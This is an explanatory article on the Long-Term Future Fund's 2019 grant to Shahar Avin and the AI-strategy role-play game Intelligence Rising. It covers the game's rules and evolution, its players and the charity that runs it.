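# The Long-Term Future Fund's 2019 grant to Shahar Avin and the AI futures game Intelligence Rising

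## The 2019 grant and the reasons for it

Intelligence Rising is a role-play exercise about the future of artificial intelligence. Players form teams that represent governments and technology companies and compete to build increasingly advanced AI. A facilitator runs the session and decides the results of their moves. Shahar Avin, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, had been working on an early version of the exercise since 2017. In spring 2019, the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) awarded him $40,000 to scale it up.

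The LTFF pools donations and makes grants that aim to improve the long-term future, including grants for AI safety. It is part of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where money and effort do the most good. In 2019, a committee of five volunteers chose its grants, and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that ran the fund, had to approve each one. Avin trained in the history and philosophy of science and worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge research centre that studies threats to humanity's survival.

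### The decision

The round was initially open to applications for about a month. After an unexpected donation of about $715,000, the committee reopened applications for another two weeks. The Long-Term Future Fund (2019) then announced on the Effective Altruism Forum that it had recommended 23 grants, worth $923,150, from roughly 100 applications. Two of the 23 later dropped out and were funded privately. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) lists the final total as $875,150 for 21 grantees.

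Avin's $40,000 was about 4.6% of that total. It was the eighth-largest grant, close to the average of just under $41,700 and above the median of $30,000. The fund dates the payout to 21 March 2019, but this is hard to reconcile with the forum announcement, which has April in its title and lists every grant as a recommendation still awaiting CEA's checks. Avin probably got the money after 21 March.

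For most grants, the committee member who was most enthusiastic about the project wrote a public explanation. Matt Wage wrote the 40-word explanation for Avin's grant. The money would help Avin hire an academic research assistant and pay for other research expenses. Wage's reasons for the grant were that the committee thought well of Avin's past work and that several people it trusted had recommended him.

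Wage linked to a report as an example of that past work but did not give its title. The most likely candidate is *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a study of how criminals and hostile states might exploit AI. Avin was the second of its many authors. Helen Toner, who sat on the committee in 2019, was also an author, so if this is the right report, the committee knew it first-hand.

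Only Avin's one-line summary of the project mentions role-play. It begins "Scaling up scenario role-play for AI strategy research and training" and also lists a better pipeline for new researchers as a goal. Wage did not argue that role-play is a good way to study AI, or explain why the project needed an assistant. Neither the note nor the two later papers in which Avin's team thanks the fund name an assistant.

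Other grants in the round got far more explanation. Oliver Habryka wrote up 14 of them, including roughly 500 words on a $30,000 grant to Alex Turner, a doctoral student working on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend). Habryka doubted that Turner's line of research would get far, and admitted that the grant would probably not have gone ahead, at least at that size, without endorsements from other researchers. That decision also relied heavily on trusted opinion, but readers can see where it affected the decision and dispute it, whereas Wage's note gives them very little to dispute. The fund attributed the uneven lengths to how much time each member had, so the brevity of Wage's note is weak evidence about how strongly the committee backed Avin.

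None of the more than 180 comments on the forum announcement is about Avin's grant either. Many are hostile, objecting to such things as a plan to give Harry Potter fan fiction to mathematics olympiad medallists. One commenter went through the thread and counted four other grants, worth $138,000 together, that had drawn unresolved objections from several people.

The thread helps explain why recommendations mattered so much. Committee members first scored each application from −5 to +5, mostly independently, and then argued over the promising ones in video calls. Late in the process they switched to a system that gave each member more discretion over part of the budget, with a veto for the others, and ended up with nearly the same list. They had little time for this work. In the comments on the Long-Term Future Fund's post, Habryka estimated that checking an applicant the committee knew nothing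 about takes at least five hours and often ten, and he expected the average grant to do net harm if nobody put in those hours. A recommendation from someone the committee trusted substituted for that checking.

Some commenters disliked this reliance on recommendations because it favours people with the right connections. It seems a reasonable shortcut in Avin's case, since he had a university post and a public record, and colleagues could speak to both. But a recommendation of a person is poor evidence about a method, so readers have to judge the method from Avin's own papers.

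### The case for role-play

In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, a review first published in 2019, Avin (2024) goes through the ways people try to think about where AI is heading and finds a problem with each. Novels and films are plentiful, but their makers have to entertain, so they tend to depict utopia or catastrophe, and robots with bodies. Experts who write books from within one discipline argue well but tend to predict badly. Surveys of experts record what they believe but not why, and the respondents could all be wrong in the same way. Extrapolating from trends fails when a technology advances suddenly. Video games let the audience act, but only within a world that someone else has already built.

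According to Avin, role-play lets experts and other interested people build the scenario together. The AI role-play games he could find were hobby products such as *Revolt of the Machines*, and he thought they probably shared the faults of fiction. He concluded that there was an "unmet need for realistic and engaging AI futures role-play game systems". He acknowledged that a session depends on who is in the room and how good the facilitator is, and that gaps in players' knowledge can stall it.

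In the 2024 reprint, Avin says this conclusion led directly to Intelligence Rising. But he had already taken part in a first AI role-play in 2017, before the survey came out.

A more formal argument comes from Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*. They start from the policy scholar Edward Parson, who held that role-play suits problems where the stakes justify a large investment in understanding decisions but the complexity defeats standard methods of analysis. From Parson they take three conditions, and they add two from the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong:

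1. The key outcomes depend on the interacting decisions of several agents.
2. The choices open to those agents are ambiguous or poorly known.
3. Large numbers of complex organisations may have to work together.
4. People expect large changes.
5. The decision-makers are in conflict.

The first three are included because several agents, each with a long and vague list of options, generate far more possible paths than one expert can follow. The fourth is included because small changes can be forecast without a game, by extrapolating from the past. The fifth is included because opposition pushes players to invent moves they otherwise wouldn't have.

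AI meets the first four fairly well. What the United States does about advanced AI depends on what China and a few companies do, and in 2019 nobody had a settled list of the laws, treaties or acts of sabotage that might be used. The fifth is more of a problem. Governments and companies do compete over AI, but a researcher would also want to find out how far they will fight and how far they will cooperate. A game that needs conflict to work will cast its players as rivals, so some of the rivalry seen in play will be a result of the game's design.

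Meeting the conditions only makes role-play worth trying. As evidence that it works, Avin and colleagues point to research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong on forecasting decisions in conflicts. When subjects tried to put themselves in the other person's shoes, their forecasts were very poor, and experts had no useful advantage over novices. When subjects instead took the parts of the protagonists and interacted in those roles, their groups' decisions predicted the real ones much more accurately. The proposed explanation is that people cannot work out in their heads how several characters with clashing goals will react to each other, which a group acting out the conflict does not have to do. Avin and colleagues cite an encyclopaedia entry on forecasting principles for this result and give no accuracy figures, so their paper does not show how large the advantage was.

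These results plausibly carry over in part to AI decades ahead. The experiments tested how parties respond to each other in a given situation, and a president who learns that a rival state is ahead in AI is in that kind of position. But the experimenters worked from a real conflict, with known parties and a known dispute, and could check the answers against a real outcome. For a game that runs into the 2030s, someone first has to invent the situation, including which AI systems exist by then, what they can do, and how quickly they arrived. In the early games, the facilitator largely did this. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that the results of players' actions depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model". If that model is wrong, the players may respond to it very realistically and still tell us little about the decisions that real leaders will face.

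The designers also sped up the technology on purpose. Their scenarios place dramatic advances in a political world that players still recognise, partly because they doubted that they could portray the politics of 2050 or 2100 realistically. They also chose the fast pace for drama, and because preparation matters most if the changes do come within decades. They told players about this bias after every game. Their reasons are sensible, but they don't make the exercise a better forecast.

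They also want both accuracy and surprise from role-play, and these aims are in tension. They value sessions that produce "black swans", improbable events with large effects that ordinary forecasting misses. But the experiments rewarded groups for predicting what actually happened, and a session that arrives at an unlikely future would normally count as a miss. The forecasting results therefore give little support to role-play as a way of exploring strange possibilities, which is closer to what Avin was doing, and no support to role-play as training, the other use in his summary for the fund.

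Avin and colleagues also cite some experiments that count against role-play. In one, people given identical data made significantly different forecasts depending on the role they played. In another, players interpreted the same briefing material in ways that favoured their assigned side. Avin and colleagues conclude that role-play needs larger and more varied groups. That seems right, but playing a role changes how a person reads the evidence, and adding more players would not obviously correct this.

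The survey's more modest argument is easier to defend. The other methods had known weaknesses, hardly anyone had tried serious role-play on long-term AI, and $40,000 was not much to spend on an attempt.

### From the grant to the game

Wage's note does not mention Intelligence Rising. The clearest evidence linking the grant to the game is in the 2020 paper, which acknowledges an LTFF grant "awarded to Shahar Avin". The funder, recipient and subject all match, so there is little doubt that this is the 2019 grant. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) also names the LTFF as the initial funder of the research, and adds that later funding came from a donation by Ramana Kumar.

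Avin's own centre, CSER, provides looser confirmation. Its page about the game, *Intelligence Rising*, first names the project at the point when Avin receives a "seed grant" and begins to work with people at several universities and other institutions. CSER does not identify the funder, but the timing fits the LTFF, since the team built the first structured version of the game in late summer 2019, a few months after the round, and the 2020 paper already directs readers to a website called Intelligence Rising.

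The project began before the grant. By the time they wrote the 2020 paper, Avin and colleagues had spent two years on the exercise and run it more than 30 times, with groups of 3 to 70 people. Well over half of those two years came before the money, so "scaling up" was an accurate description. None of the three acknowledgements includes an amount or a breakdown of spending, so they do not show whether Avin ever hired the assistant.

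### An outside review of the fund's grants

The committee had no plan to check how its grants turned out. When asked about this on the forum, Habryka replied that proper follow-up would take more time than the members had, and that for now they would look at past results when a grantee applied again.

In 2021 Nuño Sempere, who was outside the fund, reviewed its November 2018 and April 2019 rounds in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*. Ozzie Gooen, who had received $70,000 in the April 2019 round, suggested the review. Sempere briefly searched for each grantee on Google, the EA Forum and LessWrong (a discussion site popular with people who work on AI risk) and drew what conclusions he could, aiming to get 80% of the value in 20% of the time. He skipped five grants, worth $195,000 in total, because of perceived conflicts of interest, and sorted the other 23 as follows.

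| Outcome | Grants | Funding | Share of funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | 18% |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | 13% |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | 36% |

Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40%, which he found a little disappointing but perhaps about right for a fund that makes risky bets. His table allows a more favorable reading, since 11 of the 23 grants (48%) met or beat expectations, or 11 of 17 if one excludes the six about which he found almost nothing.

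Those six matter a great deal because they received more than a third of the money. Sempere was at first inclined to count a grant as a failure if he could find no results from it. When he followed up on some of the grants, he learned that several people had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. He also knew he lacked inside information, and described his evaluations as fairly speculative.

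For that reason, and because a bad public review could hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk, Sempere kept the grant-by-grant version private and shared it with some of the fund's members. He published two verdicts as examples. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, had done better than expected with $39,000. Vyacheslav Matyuhin, who ran a community centre in Moscow, had done about as well as expected with $50,000. Avin's grant could be in any row of the table, or among the five that Sempere skipped.

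He observed more generally that grantees who already had experience with the work they proposed seemed to have done significantly better than the rest. Avin had been running AI role-plays for more than a year when he applied, so by that pattern his was one of the less risky grants in the round.

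## How the game works and how it changed

In July 2017, Avin visited the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford research centre concerned with humanity's long-term prospects. There he took part in a role-play about the future of AI with Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page, who both worked at FHI. According to CSER, the session "did not end well", but over the next two years Avin developed the idea in Cambridge with James Fox, an Oxford computer scientist, and Ross Gruetzemacher, who wrote his doctoral dissertation on forecasting transformative AI.

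### The freeform version

At first the game had no fixed rules. Players usually picked their own roles, including presidents, generals, company executives, campaigners and United Nations officials, and could attempt anything they had time for. Before some sessions, the facilitator spent 15 to 30 minutes with each player, developing the role and asking which strategic questions interested them. At other times the facilitator only listed the roles and left players to research them.

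Avin and colleagues describe games of four to eight turns. Each turn represented one or two years, and the story began between 2020 and 2028. Players negotiated, then took private and public actions. The facilitator decided the outcomes, sometimes with a random number generator, and reported them to individual teams or to everyone in a "world update". Players had to pursue their role's goals within realistic limits, but the designers didn't want them to be too cautious. As a rule of thumb, one action in ten should be something the player thought 10% likely.

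Avin and colleagues describe how the world stood at the end of one game in Cambridge, in which three players acted as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. By 2035, unemployment had reached 17.1%, but most people were content because of social services such as a universal basic income. Several sources had confirmed to the *New York Times* the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The sources' confidence that it was safe ranged from 25% to 75%. China was about to send the first 10,000 residents to a small city on Mars.

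The 17.1% was part of the facilitator's story, not the output of an economic model. After each game, the facilitator revealed anything still secret, and players could object to how the facilitator had resolved their actions. The designers valued this as a check on the facilitator's biases and gaps in knowledge, though it came too late to change that game.

Sessions were hard to compare because the format allowed so much freedom. Avin and colleagues could list topics that had come up, such as espionage, unemployment, and AI and religion, but struggled to find patterns. The format also demanded a lot from the facilitator. The designers wrote fixed rules to ease both problems. CSER credits the rules with making sessions more consistent, letting a wider range of people take part fully, and reducing the expertise needed to run a game.

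### The structured version

The team wrote the first full set of rules at a five-day design workshop at FHI in late summer 2019, where Eran Dror and Anders Sandberg joined the three existing designers. They produced a tabletop exercise, a discussion-based simulation that people play in a few hours with set roles and some rules.

The game had four teams of two. One team played the American president and secretary of defense, and another played the Chinese president and minister of national defense. These two teams could compete or cooperate. The other two teams represented Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Tencent, a Chinese technology company, each with a chief executive and a head of its AI lab. Players received sheets describing their organisation and character.

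In each turn, the teams negotiate and then commit to their moves without knowing what the others have chosen. The facilitator resolves all the moves together, so a team can't wait to see whether a rival keeps a promise before deciding whether to keep its own. Teams can also make secret moves, which the facilitator resolves privately.

Every team makes two kinds of move. One is the policy action, which is open-ended and could be a treaty, a law or a cyberattack. Each team gets two policy actions per turn, a limit that Gruetzemacher and colleagues say "introduced an attention economy". A government that uses one on winning an election and the other on a trade dispute has none left for AI safety until the next turn.

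Four scores record what each team has to work with:

- **Soft power** is the ability to persuade, attract talent and shape events without force.
- **Hard power** is military strength.
- **Cyber power** covers both hacking and defence against it.
- **Budget** is money, which a team can use to hire researchers or build up its other powers.

Policy actions can raise or lower these scores, and the facilitator also uses the scores to decide whether later actions work.

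The other kind of move is research. Each team has a limited amount of AI "talent" and divides it among projects on a technology tree, a chart of advances in which earlier ones unlock later ones. Some projects are basic research, and others turn that research into products or capabilities. The team rolls one die for each unit of talent on a project. The designers made talent scarce so that teams would compete for it. They had noticed that in 2019 top researchers were gathering at DeepMind, Alphabet's AI lab, and that their breakthroughs attracted more.

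A score called "world chaos" tracked various harmful side effects of AI, including the possibility that hype about AI would distract governments from inequality or climate change.

In the first few games with these rules, the research options multiplied as AI capabilities grew, and some players felt overwhelmed. They chose at random, settled quickly for something good enough, or fixated on one distant technology. Avin and colleagues thought the game's mechanics partly caused this, but suspected that real decision-makers could face the same difficulty if AI speeds up AI research.

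### The online version

The team held another workshop at FHI in February 2020. The pandemic then forced them to adapt the game for online play, and in April they began testing a version on Google Slides and the chat and voice platform Discord. People with experience in game design and risk communication helped with the redesign.

They cut the technology tree down to two lanes. One covers language and AI's ability to model the world. The other covers reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) in increasingly complex environments. The tree has four levels, starting with basic research at the top and leading to radically transformative AI (RTAI), the game's term for AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. RTAI comes in two forms, AGI and Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). In the game, AGI is a system that acts in pursuit of goals. CAIS,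 an idea from the researcher Eric Drexler, is a broad collection of specialised AI services with no single agent in charge.

The designers also added "concerns", which are harmful consequences of AI products and capabilities that players can try to reduce. They designed a cycle in which companies race ahead and create concerns for governments to deal with, unless the governments act early. If players neglect the concerns, this tends to lower global stability, a score that starts at 7 out of 10 and appears to have replaced world chaos.

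Players also now had formal ways to win and lose. A team wins if it safely develops AGI or CAIS. It also wins if one of its four scores is 3 points above the next highest team's for a full turn, so a team with 8 cyber power would need every rival to stay at 5 or less. Everyone loses if global stability reaches 0 or if anyone develops RTAI without sufficient safety measures.

CSER says these additions were meant to keep the game focused on its main objectives and make it easier to evaluate. In the freeform version, players judged for themselves afterwards how well their role had done. The new conditions gave them a common standard. These conditions include a shared defeat but no shared victory. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the game as implicitly zero-sum, meaning one side's gain tends to be another's loss.

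### One turn

The full ruleset is not public. The most detailed published rules are in *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of slides that the designers prepared for players. Each team takes two actions per round, at least one of them public, and must assign all of its talent. A game has four to six rounds of about 30 minutes each.

The actions in this imaginary early turn come from examples that Gruetzemacher and colleagues give.

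| Team | Public action | Other action |
|---|---|---|
| US government | Offers more visas to AI researchers | Asks Alphabet to develop autonomous weapons |
| Chinese government | Invests in semiconductor manufacturing | Secretly hacks Alphabet to copy its research |
| Alphabet | Opens research hubs in Europe and Africa | Helps set up a joint AI safety organisation with the US government |
| Tencent | Creates university scholarships | Recruits researchers through its video games |

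The US and Alphabet teams would probably have talked before committing to these moves. Alphabet might agree to work on weapons in return for resources, or its players might argue among themselves and refuse. The Chinese team's hack depends on cyber power and dice, and the facilitator resolves it in private. If the hack works, Alphabet may not find out until much later that it has lost its lead.

Alphabet also assigns three units of talent to a General Language Model, one of the sample technologies in the slides. It rolls three dice and gets 2, 3 and 5. A 5 or 6 counts as a success, so Alphabet has one. The published rules don't specify how many successes a project needs. Each die fails two times out of three, so the chance of at least one success with three dice is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. If one success is enough, a second die raises the chance by about 22 percentage points, but a sixth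 raises it by only about 4. A team with a lot of talent would then often do better to spread it over several projects.

If Alphabet's single success is enough, the company gains one talent and unlocks new options. In a later turn, it could develop Prompt Continuation, a product worth one point of budget, or Automated Propaganda, a capability worth one point of soft power. Automated Propaganda might also create a concern about disinformation, and the US team would then have to decide whether to use one of its next two actions on it.

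Each turn covers two years and ends with the facilitator describing how the world has changed. After every second turn, the United States holds a presidential election. A die roll decides the result, but the facilitator takes into account factors such as the economy, unrest over unemployment and foreign interference. The US team may then have to represent a president from the other party.

Dice and the moderator's judgment both affect what happens in the game. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. An hour in, the US team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator told the players that this had made China more likely to invade Taiwan, where the most advanced chip factories are. No published rule links export controls to an invasion, and a different moderator could have judged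 that China would respond by building its own factories.

Facilitators can also make an action harder. When a US team tries to nationalise a company, for instance, the facilitators may require an extra roll to represent opposition in Congress, or compare soft power scores to represent a legal challenge by the company.

### The endgame

Now suppose the game is nearly over. Alphabet has completed the research that leads to AGI, but the United States and China have signed a treaty, backed by both companies, to hold off on building it.

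The facilitator can run an optional "defection check", asking each party in secret whether it will comply with the treaty. Cheating is easier if the parties put little effort into verification when they wrote it. If Alphabet cheats by putting its talent into AGI and Chinese spies discover this, China and Tencent can launch a joint cyber operation to stop or steal the project. Theft may leave both sides able to deploy RTAI on the same turn.

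Before Alphabet deploys its system, the facilitator usually asks whether the team wants to delay because of safety concerns. Alphabet goes ahead, and a dice roll decides whether the AGI is safe. The technology tree includes safety technologies, and companies that have neglected them often rush to research the missing ones at this point. Alphabet wins if the system is safe; otherwise everyone loses, including teams that kept to the treaty.

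When several teams deploy RTAI, each one rolls separately, and the story ends badly if any system is unsafe, so the danger grows with each team that deploys. If two systems each had an 80% chance of being safe, and the rolls were independent, there would be a 64% chance that both were safe. With three systems, the chance that all were safe would be 51%.

These percentages are hypothetical, because the designers have not published the odds for the safety roll or how much each piece of safety research improves them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that facilitators varied in how they judged the safety of an advanced system, so a roll that can decide the game depends partly on the facilitator. Even when players agree to wait until they are highly confident that the technology is safe, the facilitator typically still asks for a roll. The designers use the roll to represent the difficulty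 of governing AI globally and making it reliably safe.

A game can also end without RTAI, if one team gets far enough ahead in power or global stability collapses.

### Later changes

In-person games resumed in 2022, with players at first using the online materials on their laptops and phones. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that people in the same room were less distracted and often more creative, and that facilitators could follow events more easily than when players were spread across several video calls and private chats. At one participant's request, the team also gave computing power its own mechanic. Previously, the talent score had covered computing power, researchers and data together.

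The largest rule change since 2020 was the "policy tree", which the designers added in 2023. They based it on research into how governments could regulate the most advanced AI, a field that had grown and become more settled since the game's first version. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not explain how the tree works, but it may well help with a problem they had seen in earlier games, where players in government teams struggled to think of effective regulations. A menu of policies would help those players but somewhat limit the freedom that policy actions were supposed to provide.

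*Seeing the future of AI* (Axios, 2025) describes people playing around a table with cards and dice. There were still typically four teams, but the companies could now be OpenAI or the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek. Larger groups could add another company. A game took four to five hours, or about three in a shortened version. Gruetzemacher told Axios that the team had spent a lot of time trying to shorten it, but that "it just doesn't work".

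The freeform version never entirely disappeared. CSER lists five versions of the game, including freeform role-plays for large groups and for training AI researchers and senior decision-makers, as well as an educational board game.

Intelligence Rising also has at least one spin-off. Google DeepMind wanted a game about how AI might affect science and society, and used Intelligence Rising as its example. The SXSW London conference listing *Decision-Making at the Edge* identifies this game as *Science 2030*, a role-play about the next five years of AI for science. The session's presenters came from Google DeepMind, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and Technology Strategy Roleplay (TSR), the charity that now runs Intelligence Rising. *Science 2030* has a narrower subject and a shorter timescale, so it is better to think of it as a separate game than as the next version of Intelligence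 Rising.

### Why progress is fast and the actors are few

The designers sped up AI progress partly for drama and to keep the political setting familiar, and partly to teach. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they set the pace faster than their own median estimates so that players would come away thinking AI might advance sooner than they had expected. They hoped the technology tree would give a fairly accurate picture of how AI would develop over decades, but they did not intend to persuade anyone that the game's faster timeline was accurate.

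Five years later, they wrote that "to our chagrin" the sped-up pace had proved surprisingly accurate. They also called the tree a surprisingly reasonable model of progress up to 2024. As evidence that people tend to underestimate AI, they cited a 2022 forecasting tournament in which experts and professional forecasters predicted too little progress on every AI capability question that came due in 2024 or 2025.

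In this remark, the designers were admitting that their considered estimates had been too slow and that the exaggeration was closer to the truth. But they don't compare the tree with real events level by level, so it is hard to tell how close the match was. A game can also get the speed of AI progress right and still be wrong about how governments would react.

The designers included so few actors mainly because power over AI is concentrated. Only a few companies can afford the researchers and computing power that the most advanced systems need, and only a few governments directly regulate those companies. The designers had tried many other roles in the freeform games, and found that teams that could neither build nor govern advanced AI had little to do and rarely changed the outcome.

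This is a sensible reason for a four-hour game to leave out small actors. It is weaker as evidence about the real world, because a facilitator who expected small actors to be powerless would tend to make them so. Gruetzemacher and colleagues accept that other actors matter and recommend a much larger, multi-day exercise for anyone who wants to include them.

The choice of companies caused more trouble. The designers focused on giants such as Alphabet and Microsoft, but start-ups went on to produce many of the best AI systems. The designers had picked Microsoft mainly because it invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and they assumed the partnership would last. Start-ups entered the game only as sudden shocks that the facilitator introduced. Letting players represent OpenAI or DeepSeek partly fixes this.

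It does less to address another gap that Avin and colleagues had already acknowledged in 2020, which is that players see AI only from positions of power. No one plays a worker who loses a job to automation, though such workers can affect the game through the facilitator's narration or by making an election harder to win.

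## Who has played the game

The designers of Intelligence Rising hoped that some players would have real influence over AI, or would have it soon. According to CSER, one aim is to make RTAI and its risks feel more plausible, "especially to government and corporate policy teams" and to students of AI governance. Many students have played, but there is much less evidence that people in government have.

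### The players in 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues list 43 games that Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

| Type of group | Games | Paid | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think tanks and NGOs | 7 | 4 | 4 US, 1 UK, 1 Belgium, 1 remote |
| University courses | 7 | 7 | 7 UK |
| Non-academic training courses | 6 | 4 | 2 UK, 2 Belgium, 2 remote |
| Student groups | 6 | 3 | 2 UK, 1 US, 1 Singapore, 2 remote |
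| Conferences | 5 | 1 | 2 UK, 2 Sweden, 1 US |
| AI companies | 4 | 2 | 2 UK, 1 US, 1 remote |
| Academic groups | 3 | 0 | 2 UK, 1 remote |
| Other | 3 | 0 | 2 UK, 1 remote |
| Insurance companies | 2 | 1 | 1 UK, 1 France |
| **Total** | **43** | **22** | 21 UK, 7 US, 3 Belgium, 2 Sweden, 1 France, 1 Singapore, 8 remote |

The main text of their paper describes the conference games as unpaid and divides the other 38 into 22 paid games and 17 free ones, which add up to 39. The extra game is a March 2023 conference session in the United States that the list shows as paid. Without it, 21 of the 38 games were paid and 17 were free.

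University courses, student groups and training courses account for 19 of the 43 games. The seven university games were all paid games held in the UK. Some were probably repeat bookings, since CSER mentions "successive cohorts of AI PhD students" among the game's users. These players fit the purpose of the 2019 grant fairly well, because Avin's summary for the fund included training and a better pipeline for new researchers.

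Five games took place at effective altruism conferences, each with 20 to 60 players who did not know each other beforehand. In the other 38 games, an existing group of 4 to 20 people, usually 8 to 12, arranged to play together.

Most groups knew more about AI than the general public. In at least 10 games, more than half of the players already worked in AI development or governance. In another 15, more than half were training to join those fields, and another 14 included at least a couple of people working in or training for them. At most four games had no such players. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this expertise made the players' moves more realistic, which seems right. But the groups mostly heard about the game by word of mouth, in circles already interested in AI risk, and people who already worry about that risk have less to learn from a game meant to make it feel plausible.

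None of the listed games took place in China, although half of the teams usually represent Chinese organisations. Chinese players may have joined the remote games or the one in Singapore, but Britons and Americans probably made many of the decisions for the Chinese government and Tencent.

Two trends suggest that the game's market was slowly widening. Groups paid for 3 of the 13 games in 2020 and 2021, 8 of the 15 in 2022, and 11 of the 15 after that. Think tanks and NGOs booked 2 of the first 34 games but 5 of the last 9, which began in July 2023. The interest in AI policy that followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022 may explain this change. But nine games is a small sample, and the list for this period leaves out games that used the new policy tree.

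### Evidence of use by governments

The list has no government category, though some officials may have played in the three "other" games or joined a think tank's session as individuals. The two training courses and one NGO game in Belgium, home to the main EU institutions, could have reached people preparing for jobs in EU policy. This is a guess, because Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not name any of the groups.

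The best evidence of government use is in Technology Strategy Roleplay's *Annual Report and Unaudited Financial Statements* (2024). It lists five main types of client the charity has had so far, including government teams that work on AI policy or on foresight about AI and other technologies. The report carries more weight than a claim on a website because the charity's board approved it and Avin signed it as a trustee. But it does not name the governments, or show how many games they played or how senior the players were.

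The charity's report and the list of 43 games can both be accurate. TSR recorded 19 games between November 2022 and spring 2024, but the list has only 14 from those months. At least five games are therefore missing from the list, perhaps because they used the policy tree or had other facilitators. One or more of these could have been for a government team.

Brammer, Vora and colleagues similarly write in the later *Science 2030* that more than 250 people "from governments, tech firms, think tanks and beyond" have played Intelligence Rising. They must have written this in April 2025 or later, because they refer to *AI 2027*, a fictional account of rapid AI progress published that month. Two of the four authors, Avin and Anine Andresen, have worked on Intelligence Rising, so this is not independent confirmation of what the charity reported. *Science 2030* does not say how many of these players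 came from governments.

The figure of 250 is surprisingly low. Given the range of group sizes that Gruetzemacher and colleagues report, the 43 games must have had at least 308 places. That minimum assumes one conference game of 60 people, four conference games of 20, one ordinary game of 20 and 37 ordinary games of four. With the more usual 8 to 12 players, the total would be well over 400. Some people may have played more than once, but probably not enough to explain the difference.

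More likely, the 250 covers only the period since the charity Technology Strategy Roleplay took over. The charity multiplied its 19 recorded games by an assumed average of eight players to estimate that about 150 people had played between November 2022 and spring 2024. Another 100 over the following year or so would be plausible.

TIME reported that the 12 players in the Paris game included former officials. They may still have useful contacts and can describe how governments behave under pressure, but they no longer make the decisions. Neither the charity's report nor the list of 43 games identifies a session with serving civil servants or legislators.

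In March 2025, Gruetzemacher told Axios that he would like to bring the game to people in Washington, especially members of the Trump administration. He wanted them to see that developing AI responsibly requires some coordination on algorithms. He described this as a matter of national security, unrelated to the diversity programmes that the administration opposed.

His remark suggests that senior members of the new administration had not yet played, since he described reaching them as a hope. Other American officials may have. Seven of the listed games were in the United States, including two for think tanks, and the change of administration two months earlier would have replaced many of the relevant people.

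This evidence makes it likely that some government teams have played, probably in a small minority of games. There is no good evidence that any minister, agency head or legislator has played while in office.

### The charity

TSR registered as a charity in November 2022 and took over running Intelligence Rising, which CSER had developed with eight collaborators. Its aims include educating "current and future decision makers" about technologies such as AI. Avin chairs the board. The other two founding trustees were Jessica Bland, who also worked at CSER, and Peter Glenday of the School of International Futures, an organisation that helps others plan for the long term. In early 2024, the nine original collaborators gave the charity the game's intellectual property.

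The change made the game less dependent on the people who had designed it. TSR appointed a chief operating officer, Sanjana Kashyap, in June 2023. By spring 2024, TSR had at least eight facilitators, four of them still in training, and had begun to pay for much of the work volunteers used to do. New facilitators also tried the game in other languages. With one academic partner, TSR spread a single game over three sessions and added a seminar, which gave players more time to discuss what they had done.

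In its first 18 months, to 5 April 2024, TSR had an income of about £231,700 and spent about £192,500. Both figures overstate the size of its work on games because they include about £150,000 that three philanthropic organisations gave for a documentary film. TSR passed that money on to the film's producer, Nice Light. Without the film, its income was about £82,000 and its spending about £43,000.

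Only £8,745 of this came from clients' fees. The list of 43 games includes ten paid games from the same months, so the charity received less than £900 per paid game on average. That is cheap for a session with an expert facilitator, and it helps explain how student groups could afford to play. But the fees were far too little to support the charity, which the trustees wanted to become self-sufficient.

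Donations covered most of the difference. One person gave £50,000 in March 2023, and TSR received about £13,000 in Gift Aid, a tax refund that UK charities can claim on donations. The trustees do not name the donor. It may have been Ramana Kumar, whose donation Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge in their paper.

TSR also inherited some money that the LTFF had granted for Intelligence Rising before the charity existed. The amount was probably small, since the donor's gift and the Gift Aid leave less than £10,000 of the general-use donations unaccounted for. It could be the remainder of the 2019 grant, but three years had passed, so a later grant from the fund seems at least as likely.

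The film was connected to three "high-stakes" games, which TSR helped design and run with an unnamed AI consultancy. The partners wanted to bring together people from industry, government and civil society, and to publish what they learned. They had held two of the games by spring 2024 and planned the third for July. The trustees do not say who came, but if the intended players did, these games may have reached more senior people than the ordinary workshops did.

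TSR's annual rate of income then roughly doubled, though how much of the new money was for games is unclear. The Charity Commission's *Financial history Technology Strategy Roleplay* lists income of £306,500 and spending of about £220,100 for the year to April 2025. The commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, marks income from government contracts and grants as "N/A" for both periods. The accounts therefore provide no evidence for the claim that governments have been clients. However, "N/A" is not the same as zero, and a government team could have played without paying or had its fee recorded as ordinary income.

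### Science 2030

Google DeepMind chose science as the subject of *Science 2030*, the game it designed with TSR, partly because it believes science could be the most consequential use of AI.

Brammer and colleagues argue that existing ways of preparing for AI, such as policy papers, roundtables and formal government requests for information, are often too slow or too vague. They see more value in quantitative forecasts, such as those from the research group Epoch AI and the forecasting site Metaculus, and in vivid stories such as *AI 2027*. But a reader of a forecast or story does not have to make any of the decisions in it. In a role-play, a funder who delays a decision finds out what the other players do in the meantime.

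This is a good reason to use games alongside forecasts, but it isn't evidence that people make the same kinds of choices in a game as they would at work. Players have to decide quickly and with little at stake, which could make their choices less realistic.

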